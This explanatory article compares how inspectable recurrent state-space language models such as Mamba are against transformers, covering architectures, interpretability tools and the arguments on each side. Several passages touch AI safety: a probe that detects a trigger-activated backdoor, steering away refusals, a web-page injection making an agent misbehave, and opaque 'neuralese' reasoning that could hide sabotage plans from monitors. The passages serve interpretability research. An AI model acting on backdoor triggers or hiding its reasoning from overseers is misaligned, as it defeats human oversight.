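# Are models with explicit state dynamics easier to inspect than transformers?

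## What explicit state is, and what it means to inspect a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. Good predictions depend on earlier text, so every language model needs some record of it, but the form of that record differs between designs. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, keeps a separate entry for every earlier token. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size set of numbers and overwrites them at each token by a rule that its designers wrote down. These numbers are the model's explicit state, and how they change under the rule (fading, settling at a fixed point, cycling) is its state dynamics.

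Recurrent networks predate transformers, which largely replaced them in language work. Recurrent designs returned with Mamba, released in December 2023, and its relatives. Several large language models now contain recurrent layers, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the old hope that recurrent networks would be easier to inspect now matters in practice. Researchers can print every number inside either kind of model, but they still cannot say what most of the numbers mean. A compact state with a known update rule might make them easier to interpret, or it might only move the difficulty elsewhere.

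### How a transformer keeps its past

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer l (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h_l = h_(l-1) + Attention(h_(l-1)) + MLP(h'_l)

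where h'_l is the vector after attention has made its addition, and the MLP is a small network that works on one token position at a time. The plus signs matter most here. No layer replaces the vector. Each layer reads it and adds something, so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written up to that point. This running total is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position.

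Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and at position t each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The head compares its query with the key of every token up to t, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

w_(t,j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

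y_t = Σ_j w_(t,j) v_j

Here d is the length of a key, and the step with the exponentials is the softmax. If "Anna lives in Oslo" appears early in a text and a question about Anna's city comes later, a head could put nearly all its weight on the position of "Oslo" and copy that value forward. Any later token may need any earlier key and value, so the model stores them all in the key-value cache. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that attention does not compress its context at all, which makes it very effective but inefficient on long texts.

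### How a recurrent model keeps its past

The simplest modern recurrent layer, a state-space model, has two equations:

s_t = A s_(t-1) + B x_t

y_t = C s_t

The input is x_t, the state is s_t and the output is y_t. A sets how much of the old state survives, B sets what the new token writes, and C sets what the layer reads out. Take a state of a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1. A token adds its full value on arrival, nine tenths of it counts one step later, and after ten steps about 35% is left. With A = 1 nothing would ever fade, and with A above 1 the state would grow without limit. For a state of many numbers, the eigenvalues of the matrix A play the same part. Written out over time, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, do, the state is a plain sum over the past:

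s_t = B x_t + A B x_(t-1) + A² B x_(t-2) + …

Constant coefficients suit sound better than language. Gu and Dao illustrate the problem with a task called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler. A layer with constant A and B treats every token alike, so it has no means of keeping some and skipping others. Mamba computes the coefficients from the current token instead. Each token produces its own B_t and C_t, and also a positive step size Δ_t, and the update becomes

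s_t = exp(Δ_t a) s_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

where a is a negative number that training sets and the text does not alter. The step size therefore governs forgetting and writing together. If a = -1, a step of 3 leaves about 5% of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step of 0.01 leaves 99% and writes almost nothing. In the original Mamba each number in the state has its own a, and the numbers do not mix with one another during the update. Mamba-2 uses one a for a whole block of state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, let a vary with the token as well, though they found that this made little difference to performance.

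The update is still linear in the state, so doubling the old state doubles its contribution. But the coefficients now depend on the text, after earlier layers have processed it in highly nonlinear ways. In the constant version, an engineer can read the decay rate off the weights. Mamba's decay rate depends on both the weights and the text, so its dynamics aren't fully known until the model runs on a particular text.

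Linear attention arrives at nearly the same equations from the other direction. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the softmax with a simple product of transformed queries and keys. Without the exponential, the order of multiplication is free. The layer no longer has to compare each query with every stored key. It can add up the products of values and keys as they arrive, and multiply the total by the query afterwards. Leaving out the transformation and a scaling term, that gives

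S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

The product v_t k_tᵀ is a full matrix in which each entry is one number from the value times one number from the key. The matrix S_t stores the whole past without growing. If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to the third key returns the third value exactly. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys, and beyond that the returned values start to mix. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to reinforcement learning on language models, also puts the capacity of a head this size at about 128 associations.

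Later versions add ways to erase. In Gated DeltaNet, the variant inside Qwen3.5, the update is roughly

S_t = g_t S_(t-1) (I - b_t k_t k_tᵀ) + b_t v_t k_tᵀ

The bracket removes a share b_t of what the matrix held under the current key, and the new value takes its place. The gate g_t, between 0 and 1, can clear the whole matrix within a few tokens. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plain DeltaNet, which lacks this gate, cannot forget quickly. The paper places linear attention, the Mamba line and the DeltaNet line in one family, with a finite state, a linear update and different gates. In his Goomba Lab essay *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, Mamba co-author Albert Gu likewise treats these models as much closer to each other than to softmax attention. Evidence about one of them therefore at least suggests what may be true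 of the others.

Examining only the matrix would miss part of a Gated DeltaNet layer's state. The layer also keeps a short window of recent inputs for a convolution (a weighted blend of neighbouring positions), and according to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), this window affects both what the layer writes into the matrix and what it reads out. Recurrent language models also have a residual stream, as transformers do. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes both kinds of model as stacks of blocks that have the same residual connections and MLPs and differ only in the layer that carries information between tokens. A recurrent model can therefore be inspected in the same places as a transformer, except that it has a state instead of a cache.

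### How large the two records are

A transformer with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each adds 65,536 numbers to its cache for every token (2 × 32 × 8 × 128, where the 2 counts one key and one value). A recurrent model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a 128-by-128 matrix in each head has a state of 32 × 32 × 128 × 128 numbers, about 16.8 million, however many tokens it has read. The transformer's cache reaches that size at 256 tokens, which is about one long paragraph.

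| Tokens read | Numbers in the cache | Numbers in the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 million | 16.8 million |
| 256 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| 8,192 | 537 million | 16.8 million |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 16.8 million |

Figures for actual models follow the same pattern. For models of 1.5 billion parameters, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) lists a transformer cache of 25.77 GB at 128,000 tokens, about a thousand times the state of Mamba-2 (26 MB) or Gated DeltaNet (20 MB). In Llama-3-70B, a much larger transformer, the cache for one text of that length takes 42 GB, according to the calculation in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). On short texts, the fixed state can be larger than the cache. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) gives the storage of a Mamba-2 hybrid as 17.5 MB of fixed state plus 5 KB of cache per token, so the fixed state is larger until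 about 3,500 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid has 28 MB of fixed state, which the cache exceeds after about 5,600 tokens.

So the example state is compact only compared with a very large cache. Reading it at one number per second would take 194 days, and the next token would change it. The cache is larger, but it has the advantage of addresses. Entry 512 belongs to token 512, even if attention in lower layers has already mixed earlier tokens into it. A fixed-size state holds all past tokens in the same numbers, so, as *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) notes, it keeps no individually addressable record of them.

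### Related designs

Hybrid models alternate recurrent layers with full-attention layers, so they carry both a fixed-size state and a growing cache. Goomba Lab puts the best mix at between three and ten recurrent layers for each attention layer. The attention layers can look up exact details from much earlier in the input, which a fixed-size matrix cannot guarantee.

A looped model applies the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Its recurrence runs through the depth of the network, while Mamba's runs along the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calls the first kind vertical and the second horizontal. An energy-based model assigns a single number, called the energy, to each possible answer or internal configuration, and a system that uses the model searches for a configuration with low energy. A spiking network consists of units that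 build up charge over time and send a brief pulse when the charge crosses a threshold, roughly as nerve cells do. These designs all have a state and a rule for changing it, but the state holds different things in each, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

### What it means to inspect a model

"Interpretable" can mean several things. Engels and colleagues distinguish two of them in their study of a Google model that writes text by repeatedly revising a whole block of it. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its internal state, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

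A toy network that checks brackets shows the difference between variable and algorithmic transparency. Its state is one number, s_t = s_(t-1) + x_t, where x_t is +1 for an opening bracket, -1 for a closing bracket and 0 for anything else. Someone who knows that a snapshot of 3 means three brackets are open has variable transparency. They have algorithmic transparency if they also know that the count changes by one at each bracket, and that the network permits a closing bracket only while the count is above zero.

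A researcher may discover that a direction in a trained network's activity tracks bracket depth without knowing how the network updates it. Mamba is closer to the opposite case. Its update rule is public, and a computer can list every coefficient for a given text, but the numbers the rule acts on have no known meaning. Knowing the update rule is therefore not enough for algorithmic transparency. Attention has an equally exact formula, and in both designs the hard part is working out what training has done with the formula. If explicit state has an advantage, it must come from something more specific, such as fewer paths for information to travel or dynamics simple enough to analyse.

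Control is a separate aim, which means deliberately changing or limiting a model's behaviour by acting on its internals. Achieving the other two aims does not guarantee it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm that it causes a behaviour and still fail to control that behaviour reliably, partly because other components may compensate. Control also does not require much understanding, since some interventions work although nobody can explain in detail why.

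### The basic tools

Most inspection methods look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. A feature is often a direction in the space of activity vectors, so moving a vector along one direction might represent "more French". According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap a little. One neuron might then respond to both French text and dates, which would explain why reading neurons one at a time works so badly. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even in a network with room for every feature.

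A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switched on. Researchers built a probe by comparing the model's activity on a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it.

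Lenses translate a model's internal activity into words. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into token scores. On the sequence A B C A B, it might show C entering the top twenty candidates for the next token at layer 6 of 12 and ranking first by the end. A lens can't be applied directly to a 128-by-128 recurrent state, because the method needs a vector in the residual stream's format and the state has a different shape.

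A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features that superposition mixes together. It rewrites each activity vector of, say, 4,096 numbers as a list of perhaps 32,768 features, with only a few dozen active, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. In a good result, one feature might respond only to the names of chemicals. Accurate rebuilding doesn't prove that the model computes with these features, since they can reproduce its activity even if it computes with different units.

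Activation patching tests whether activity inside a model affects its output. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the second run with one layer's activity replaced by that layer's activity from the first run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activity carries the information the model uses to identify the country.

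Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. To find a vector for refusal, researchers average the activity on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it answers. Adding this vector makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Steering vectors take little compute to find, but they often work less well on inputs that differ from the ones used to find them.

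Researchers developed most of these tools in their current form on transformers, especially on the residual stream. Barez and colleagues list basic questions about Mamba and RWKV (another recurrent language model) that the transformer studies have not addressed: how the recurrent state stores and updates information, whether it shows superposition, and how to trace cause and effect from one state update to the next.

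## The case that explicit state makes models easier to inspect

People who expect recurrent models to be easier to inspect give four reasons. First, a recurrent layer keeps all its memory in one known place. Second, the state changes one token at a time, so an observer can watch it change. Third, the update is linear, so engineers can analyze it with mathematics they have used for decades. Fourth, the state is a compressed summary, which might be easier to act on than a long record. Each reason depends on a different premise, and some of these premises fit older or purpose-built networks better than they fit Mamba.

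### One place to look

*Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) describes the state of a Mamba-2 layer as the layer's only memory of the context. If two different 10,000-token texts leave every layer in the same state, the model will therefore process whatever comes next in the same way. To find out whether the model can still retrieve a password from page one, an inspector only has to search the layers' states, which are bounded in size. If none of them contains any trace of the password, the model can't retrieve it.

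A transformer's cache is complete in the same sense, so completeness alone does not make recurrent models easier to inspect. But a recurrent state is both complete and fixed in size, so researchers can fit one tool to it and use that tool on texts of any length. With a transformer's cache of 100,000 entries, they would also have to work out which entries matter.

The state also gives an inspector a place to look besides the residual stream. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) use a prompt about which country borders the US state that contains the Space Needle. To answer "Canada", a model has to work out which state the Space Needle is in and keep that intermediate result available until it is needed. In a recurrent model, the result could be in the residual stream, the state or both.

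The premise that the state is the whole memory is only roughly true. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) note that, like Gated DeltaNet layers, Mamba layers have a convolution, so an inspector also needs the convolution's short window. Hybrid models are a bigger exception. Wang and Reid call their combined reading of the hybrid Nemotron-3.5 incomplete because it leaves out the attention layers' cache.

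### One token at a time

A recurrent network reads tokens in order, so an observer can feed it one token and see what changes in the state. Am8ryllis, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument in *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* (2022). If the update is linear, the observer can also split each new value exactly into the part kept from the old state and the part added by the token. For example, if a number in the state was 4.0, the decay factor for this token is 0.9 and the new value is 4.1, then the layer kept 3.6 and the token added 0.5.

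A transformer's cache is a record of its state between tokens, so Am8ryllis's claim that transformers have no well-defined state there is too strong. But the model only adds to the cache and never revises an old entry. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) uses the word "bank" to illustrate a related problem. A transformer may work out only in its deep layers that the word means a river bank. The shallow layers cannot use that result at later tokens, because information never moves from a deep layer to a shallower one. The model's current interpretation of the word is then not stored in any single place. A recurrent network that fed its deepest layer back into its first would avoid this, but Mamba does not, because each of its layers passes its state only to itself.

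*Recurrent Models*, a set of unsigned research notes, predicts that recurrent networks will learn algorithms that people find more intuitive, because people are used to loops and a transformer has none unless it writes out a chain of thought.

Explicit state helps an observer only if each token's effect shows up in a few numbers whose meaning stays the same from one token to the next. The bracket counter from the previous section meets this condition. But in a language model with 16.8 million numbers in its state, a single token can change nearly all of them, and an observer would see the change without knowing what it meant. Am8ryllis therefore proposed changing the network as well.

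### Turning the network into logic

The proposal is to restrict a recurrent network's weights to three values (-1, 0 and +1), with most of them at 0, and its activations to two values. Multiplication and addition then reduce to simple digital circuits. Standard tools can simplify these circuits further, and the result is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. That number can still be enormous, since a 20-bit state has about a million possible values and a 300-bit state has more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

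There are too many states to list, but an engineer might be able to check them all with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, usually without trying every combination. The engineer could use it to check whether any state and next token would make the network output a particular word. A "no" would be a proof that covers every case, which is a stronger guarantee than any other argument in this section offers. A probe or a steering experiment covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

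Am8ryllis acknowledged that SAT solvers may struggle with circuits of even a few million connections. The plan therefore relied on the simplified network separating into mostly independent modules, and Am8ryllis had only a vague intuition that it would. Am8ryllis thought both building such a model and interpreting it were unlikely to succeed.

Commenters on the post objected mainly to the size of the network. One agreed that recurrent networks might be easier to interpret, but thought that a competitive network with such coarse weights would need many more neurons and so be no more interpretable. Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong writer, linked this to superposition, since overlapping features interfere with one another more when the numbers are coarser. Another commenter guessed that the network might need 10,000 times as many weights, but thought this could be a strength because a weight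 that does fewer things is easier to label. Am8ryllis replied that most of the weights would be zero and that simplification would remove still more, so the final number of gates could be modest even if the starting network was huge.

Nobody has settled that disagreement at the scale of a modern language model. *Hadamrnn* trains recurrent networks with sparse three-valued recurrent weights. According to its abstract, no earlier method had managed this for plain recurrent networks, which are very sensitive to changes in those weights. *growing sparse computational graphs with rnns* tried a similar idea at toy scale, pruning recurrent networks until they became readable graphs. In later comments, collected in *All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies*, Am8ryllis reported a fairly small language model made entirely of logic gates, but the tools to analyse it were still being built. By then Am8ryllis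 was unsure that the logic form was strictly better for interpretation, and called it "differently difficult".

Other researchers have tried sparsity alone in transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits behind simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models of equal quality. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used an automated test and found readable explanations for 17–35% of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers, against 5–9% in dense ones. At least part of the benefit Am8ryllis hoped for therefore comes from sparsity and doesn't require recurrence. However, making a model sparser at a fixed number of parameters makes it less capable.

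John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raises a more general doubt in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). A diagram in which rain and a sprinkler both cause a wet pavement seems transparent only because someone has labelled its parts. If random strings replaced the labels, the logic would be the same, but the reader would no longer know what the diagram was about. A circuit extracted from a language model would have no labels. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that size still matters, because five unlabelled parameters are easier to understand than 5,000, but granted that a trillion would be no more useful to a human reader than a quadrillion.

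### Decay times and stability

Linear systems are among the best understood objects in engineering, and the third argument is that this knowledge carries over. The main tool is the eigenvalue, which gives the factor by which one component of the state shrinks or grows at each step. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) points out that Mamba's transition matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are simply the entries on the diagonal, and uses them to compare how well different layers retain information. Nobody has to estimate them from the model's behaviour. As *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) explains, Mamba stores each decay rate as a logarithm, so the rate is the exponential of a stored weight:

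λ = exp(A_log)

half-life in tokens = ln 2 / (λ Δ)

Δ is Mamba's step size. With λ = 0.5 and a constant Δ of 0.1, a component loses half its content in about 14 tokens. With a Δ of 0.01, it takes about 139.

Stability conditions also limit what the state can do. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) gives the usual condition, which is that the largest eigenvalue must stay, on average, slightly below one in size to keep the numbers from exploding. If each step multiplied the state by at most 0.99, a token would keep no more than 0.7% of its original weight in the state after 500 steps. Attention has no comparable limit, since a head can put almost all its weight on a token at any distance. Such a limit would be valuable to an inspector who worries about an instruction hidden far back in a text. It would not be a full guarantee, because later layers could amplify a faint trace, and the model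 could copy the information into the state again before it faded.

Eigenvalues can also show what a layer cannot do. A layer could track whether the number of 1s in a text so far is odd or even by flipping the sign of a single number in its state at every 1, which means multiplying that number by -1. The original Mamba's factors all lie between 0 and 1, so none of its state components can work that way. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that negative eigenvalues matter for such tasks.

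This argument assumes that the dynamics are known in advance, but Mamba's are not, because its step size depends on the text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) says this dependence breaks many of the assumptions behind standard signal-processing tools and makes Mamba harder to interpret with them than earlier state-space models. The decay rates in the weights also describe only the recurrence, and *Infrared Universality* warns against treating them as the dynamics of a whole Mamba block.

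Decay rates don't give the numbers a meaning either. *Balanced State Subspaces* shows that because all the numbers in a Mamba-2 head share one decay rate, an engineer can mix them with any invertible matrix, adjust the reading and writing to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So the update rule doesn't identify any one of them as standing for, say, the speaker's name.

*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) tries to solve this by fixing the dynamics so that each number in the state is a known summary of the input's history, such as its recent average or trend. Of the four arguments, this one involves the state that comes closest to being directly readable. But it applies only to models built this way, and the paper itself describes the states of today's neural state-space models as opaque summaries of history.

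### A smaller target

The last argument is that recurrent models may be easier to steer than transformers. Paulo and colleagues expected this because a recurrent model's state is compressed. They proposed state steering, which computes a steering vector from the state and adds it back to the state. With ordinary steering, researchers add a vector at every token while the model writes. A change to the state carries forward, so one addition just before the answer might be enough.

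In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), recurrent models trained on short stories reached the same performance with a smaller state when trained with more compute. If small states turn out to be easier to inspect, developers could make models somewhat easier to inspect by shrinking the state and using more training compute.

The argument depends on compression discarding detail and leaving a clear summary. Compression could equally pack many features into the same few numbers, and then changing the state along one direction would alter several features at once.

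### A practitioner's opinion

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former scientist at the research organisation FAR.AI, said in a 2025 online exchange that recurrent networks are not necessarily worse for interpretability. In his experience they are fairly easy to interpret, and he thinks they are easier than language models. He said he is biased, since he is probably the alignment community's most prominent advocate of this work, because others have shown little interest. He also said that other features of future recurrent systems might be worse for safety.

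His opinion carries weight because few people have done this work. He co-wrote *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which partly reverse-engineers a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But a puzzle on a small grid is much simpler than human language, so his comparison may reflect the tasks as much as the architectures.

### What the four arguments predict

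If completeness helps in practice, tools that read the state should recover facts from earlier text that tools for the residual stream miss. An informative experiment would swap a small, identified part of the state between two runs and check whether one fact changes while the rest stay the same. Swapping the whole state proves little, because it has to work in a purely recurrent model. Wang and Reid divide the problem into three questions: where a known concept can be read, whether the state keeps it as the text goes on, and whether editing it changes the answer.

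If the order argument is right, researchers who claim to understand a state should be able to say, before they run the model, how the next token will change it. If the mathematical argument is right, decay times computed from the coefficients should match how long a model can use a piece of information, and should show in advance where it will fail on long texts. If the compression argument is right, a steering vector of comparable strength should change behaviour more, or more consistently, in a recurrent model than in a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. If the models aren't matched this way, a difference could come from the training instead of the state.

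## The case that it makes little difference, or makes inspection harder

People doubt that explicit state makes models easier to inspect for different reasons. Some think the two designs differ too little for it to matter, because transformers also carry a state and both designs learn from the same text. Others think a recurrent state is harder to inspect than a transformer's cache, because it blends old tokens together and might let a model reason without writing anything down. A more practical objection is that researchers built most of their inspection tools for transformers. The first two views conflict, because if the designs are practically the same, recurrence can't also make inspection much harder.

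### Every language model has a state

In his Goomba Lab essay, Gu argues that any model that generates text from left to right is in some sense a state-space model, since it holds something in memory and updates it at every token. A transformer's state is its KV cache. Gu is amused that researchers call a recurrent state "a type of KV cache", when it would be more accurate to call the cache a type of state.

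He compares the transformer to a database, which stores every observation for later use, and the recurrent model to a brain, which has a finite memory that it constantly updates. Neither a recurrent model nor a person can recite a phone book after reading it once.

Even if both designs have a state, one state may be easier to inspect than the other. Gu drew the comparison to explain what the models are good at. But an auditor would usually rather have a company's database than its bookkeeper's memory, so for inspection the comparison may even favour the transformer.

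### A Mamba layer written as attention

There is also an algebraic argument that the designs are alike. Ali and colleagues showed that a Mamba layer's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as the output of an attention head is. Take a text of three tokens and a state that starts at zero. Let A_t be the factor by which token t shrinks the old state, and let B_t include the step size. Applying s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t three times gives

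s_1 = B_1 x_1

s_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

s_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

The layer then reads out y_3 = C_3 s_3, so

y_3 = (C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1) x_1 + (C_3 A_3 B_2) x_2 + (C_3 B_3) x_3

Each bracket is the weight of one token. Suppose A_2 = 0.9, A_3 = 0.5, B_1 = 1, B_2 = 0.1, B_3 = 0.7 and C_3 = 2. The weights are then 0.9, 0.1 and 1.4, so the output depends mostly on the third and first tokens and hardly at all on the second. Computing these weights for every output token produces a triangular table of the same shape as a transformer's attention map.

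In this table, C_3 acts as a query and B_1 as a key. The product of the A's, which has no counterpart in ordinary attention, lets any token in between reduce an earlier token's weight to nearly zero. If A_2 were 0.01 instead of 0.9, the first token's weight would fall from 0.9 to 0.01, and it would fall by the same factor for any other value of C_3.

The table is also harder to read than an attention map. Mamba has no softmax, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. When the state has several numbers, each contributes its own term to the weight, and the terms can cancel. A token whose terms are +0.9 and -0.9 gets a weight of zero. It has still changed both numbers in the state, so it could affect the output at a later token with a different C.

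A model with explicit state can also have many more tables to inspect than a transformer. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model built on Mamba, which has 384 channels per layer, with a small image transformer that has 3 heads per layer. Each Mamba channel has one table for every number in its state, so with 16 numbers per channel, a layer would have 6,144 tables, compared with 3 in the transformer. They average over the channels to get one picture per layer, and report that the resulting explanations score about as well as those for transformers of similar size, though averaging can hide disagreement between channels.

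So at least the Mamba family of recurrent models has attention maps. Researchers can rewrite Mamba's update as attention, but they generally can't rewrite softmax attention as an update to a fixed-size state. Any advantage that depends on the state being small would therefore remain.

### What training teaches

Another argument that explicit state makes little difference is that what a model learns matters more for inspection than where the model stores it. Any network that predicts text well has to keep track of grammar, people and places. If two models trained on the same data learn the same concepts, most of the work of inspecting either model lies in understanding those concepts. Measured similarities between circuits in transformers and models with explicit state give this argument some support.

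*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) discusses why simple probes succeed on transformers. It cites earlier work that credits training, in which next-token prediction and gradient descent push features into linear directions. Its own explanation is that the transformer architecture passes information through linear maps, so any feature that such a map reads has to lie in the same subspace in every context.

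To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same internal activity reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged its numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A linear output layer therefore seems to force a format that a linear probe can read, which training without that layer produces only sometimes.

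Both explanations come from studies of transformers alone. But Mamba models also have an additive residual stream and a linear output layer, so both explanations predict that probes will work on Mamba's residual stream. Mamba reads its recurrent state, however, through C_t, which changes with every token, so it doesn't follow that a feature must keep the same direction there.

The strongest evidence that architecture can affect readability more than training does comes from image models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of them were. The result doesn't favour recurrent models, because those improvements had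 nothing to do with explicit state.

### Blended and overwritten contents

In the three-token example, the final state is 0.45 x_1 + 0.05 x_2 + 0.7 x_3. Inputs of 2, 2 and 0 give a state of 1.0, and so do inputs of 0, 6 and 1. Someone who sees only the 1.0 can't tell which inputs produced it. With a larger state, the same problem appears in longer texts.

The weights in Ali and colleagues' table would resolve the ambiguity, but computing them requires the coefficients of every token so far. A log of those coefficients grows with the text, much as a transformer's cache does, so the state's small size helps little in finding where a piece of information came from.

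Overwriting creates a similar problem for investigations after the fact. Suppose an instruction hidden on a web page makes an AI agent misbehave. If the agent is a transformer, the entries for that instruction are still in the cache when it stops, unless the developer has discarded them. If it is a recurrent model, the trace of the instruction may have faded from the state, so the investigator needs snapshots saved at the time or has to run the model again on the same text. Rerunning the model is often feasible, so overwriting makes investigation harder but not impossible. Overwriting is a bigger problem for the model's performance, because the model can fail to recall what was erased.

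### A complete record is not an explanation

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied an extreme case of the complete information that advocates of recurrent models value. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers, while it started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They knew every connection and could record the voltage on every wire without noise. They also knew the right answer, because engineers had designed the chip to fetch an instruction, decode it, and change the contents of a few registers.

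They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. Disabling transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but these transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which aren't specific to any game. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. A method that compresses all the activity into six signals recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal. None of these methods revealed how the chip processes instructions.

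Like a recurrent model, the processor has a small explicit state, a known update rule and a complete record. Researchers also use similar methods on neural networks when they disable components or look for activity that tracks a concept. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and short, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system. A recurrent model's state and update rule amount to such a simulation, so they don't meet this definition on their own.

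However, the experiment gives just as much reason to doubt that transformers are easy to inspect. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies it to AI models in general, and notes that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million for every transistor in the chip. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that they used the methods naively and that their games mixed many functions. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors could have taught them more, and researchers can give neural networks tasks that narrow. The study therefore shows that a complete record is not enough, but it may still help to have one.

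### Reasoning without words

Many current models write out a chain of thought that people can read before they answer. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, collects arguments about whether developers will give up this readable reasoning for "neuralese", the essay's word for reasoning in long, opaque chains of recurrence.

The essay counts 470 serial operations for each token in Qwen3-235B, from 94 layers with about five operations each. To reason for longer, the model has to write a token and continue from there. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a residual stream of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A network that fed its deepest activity back into its first layer would avoid this bottleneck and would not need to write its intermediate steps in words. The essay calls a model neuralese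 if it can perform more than 10,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through something a human can understand.

This worry mostly doesn't apply to Mamba. Its update is linear and doesn't feed back to earlier layers, so more tokens add memory without adding much depth of reasoning. The linear update also keeps training fast. As the essay explains, a model can't process all the tokens of a text in parallel if each step applies a nonlinear function to the previous state. Looped models are a more serious concern, because each loop adds to their opaque serial depth.

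Those who expect developers to switch to hidden reasoning argue that written reasoning loses information at each token, and that a model with hidden recurrence could do everything written reasoning allows, and more. They also note that companies now use a larger share of their compute for post-training (the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow the initial training on text), where recurrent models are at less of a disadvantage. Those who expect developers to keep written reasoning reply that the internet is full of human reasoning in words, while no similar collection exists for hidden reasoning. Readable reasoning also helps companies debug their models and detect misuse. The essay doesn't settle the question, but it expresses doubt that companies would keep readable reasoning for safety's sake if models with hidden reasoning turned out to be much more capable.

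One commenter objected that written reasoning already leaves a lot out. Attention carries unwritten information across the whole chain of thought, although the processing stays shallow. Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights during use, would carry it for much longer. The essay's author replied that a model too shallow to plan sabotage in a single pass would still have to write the plan down. Another commenter suggested that written reasoning might also improve capability, because a model can reread it, correct its mistakes and train on the result.

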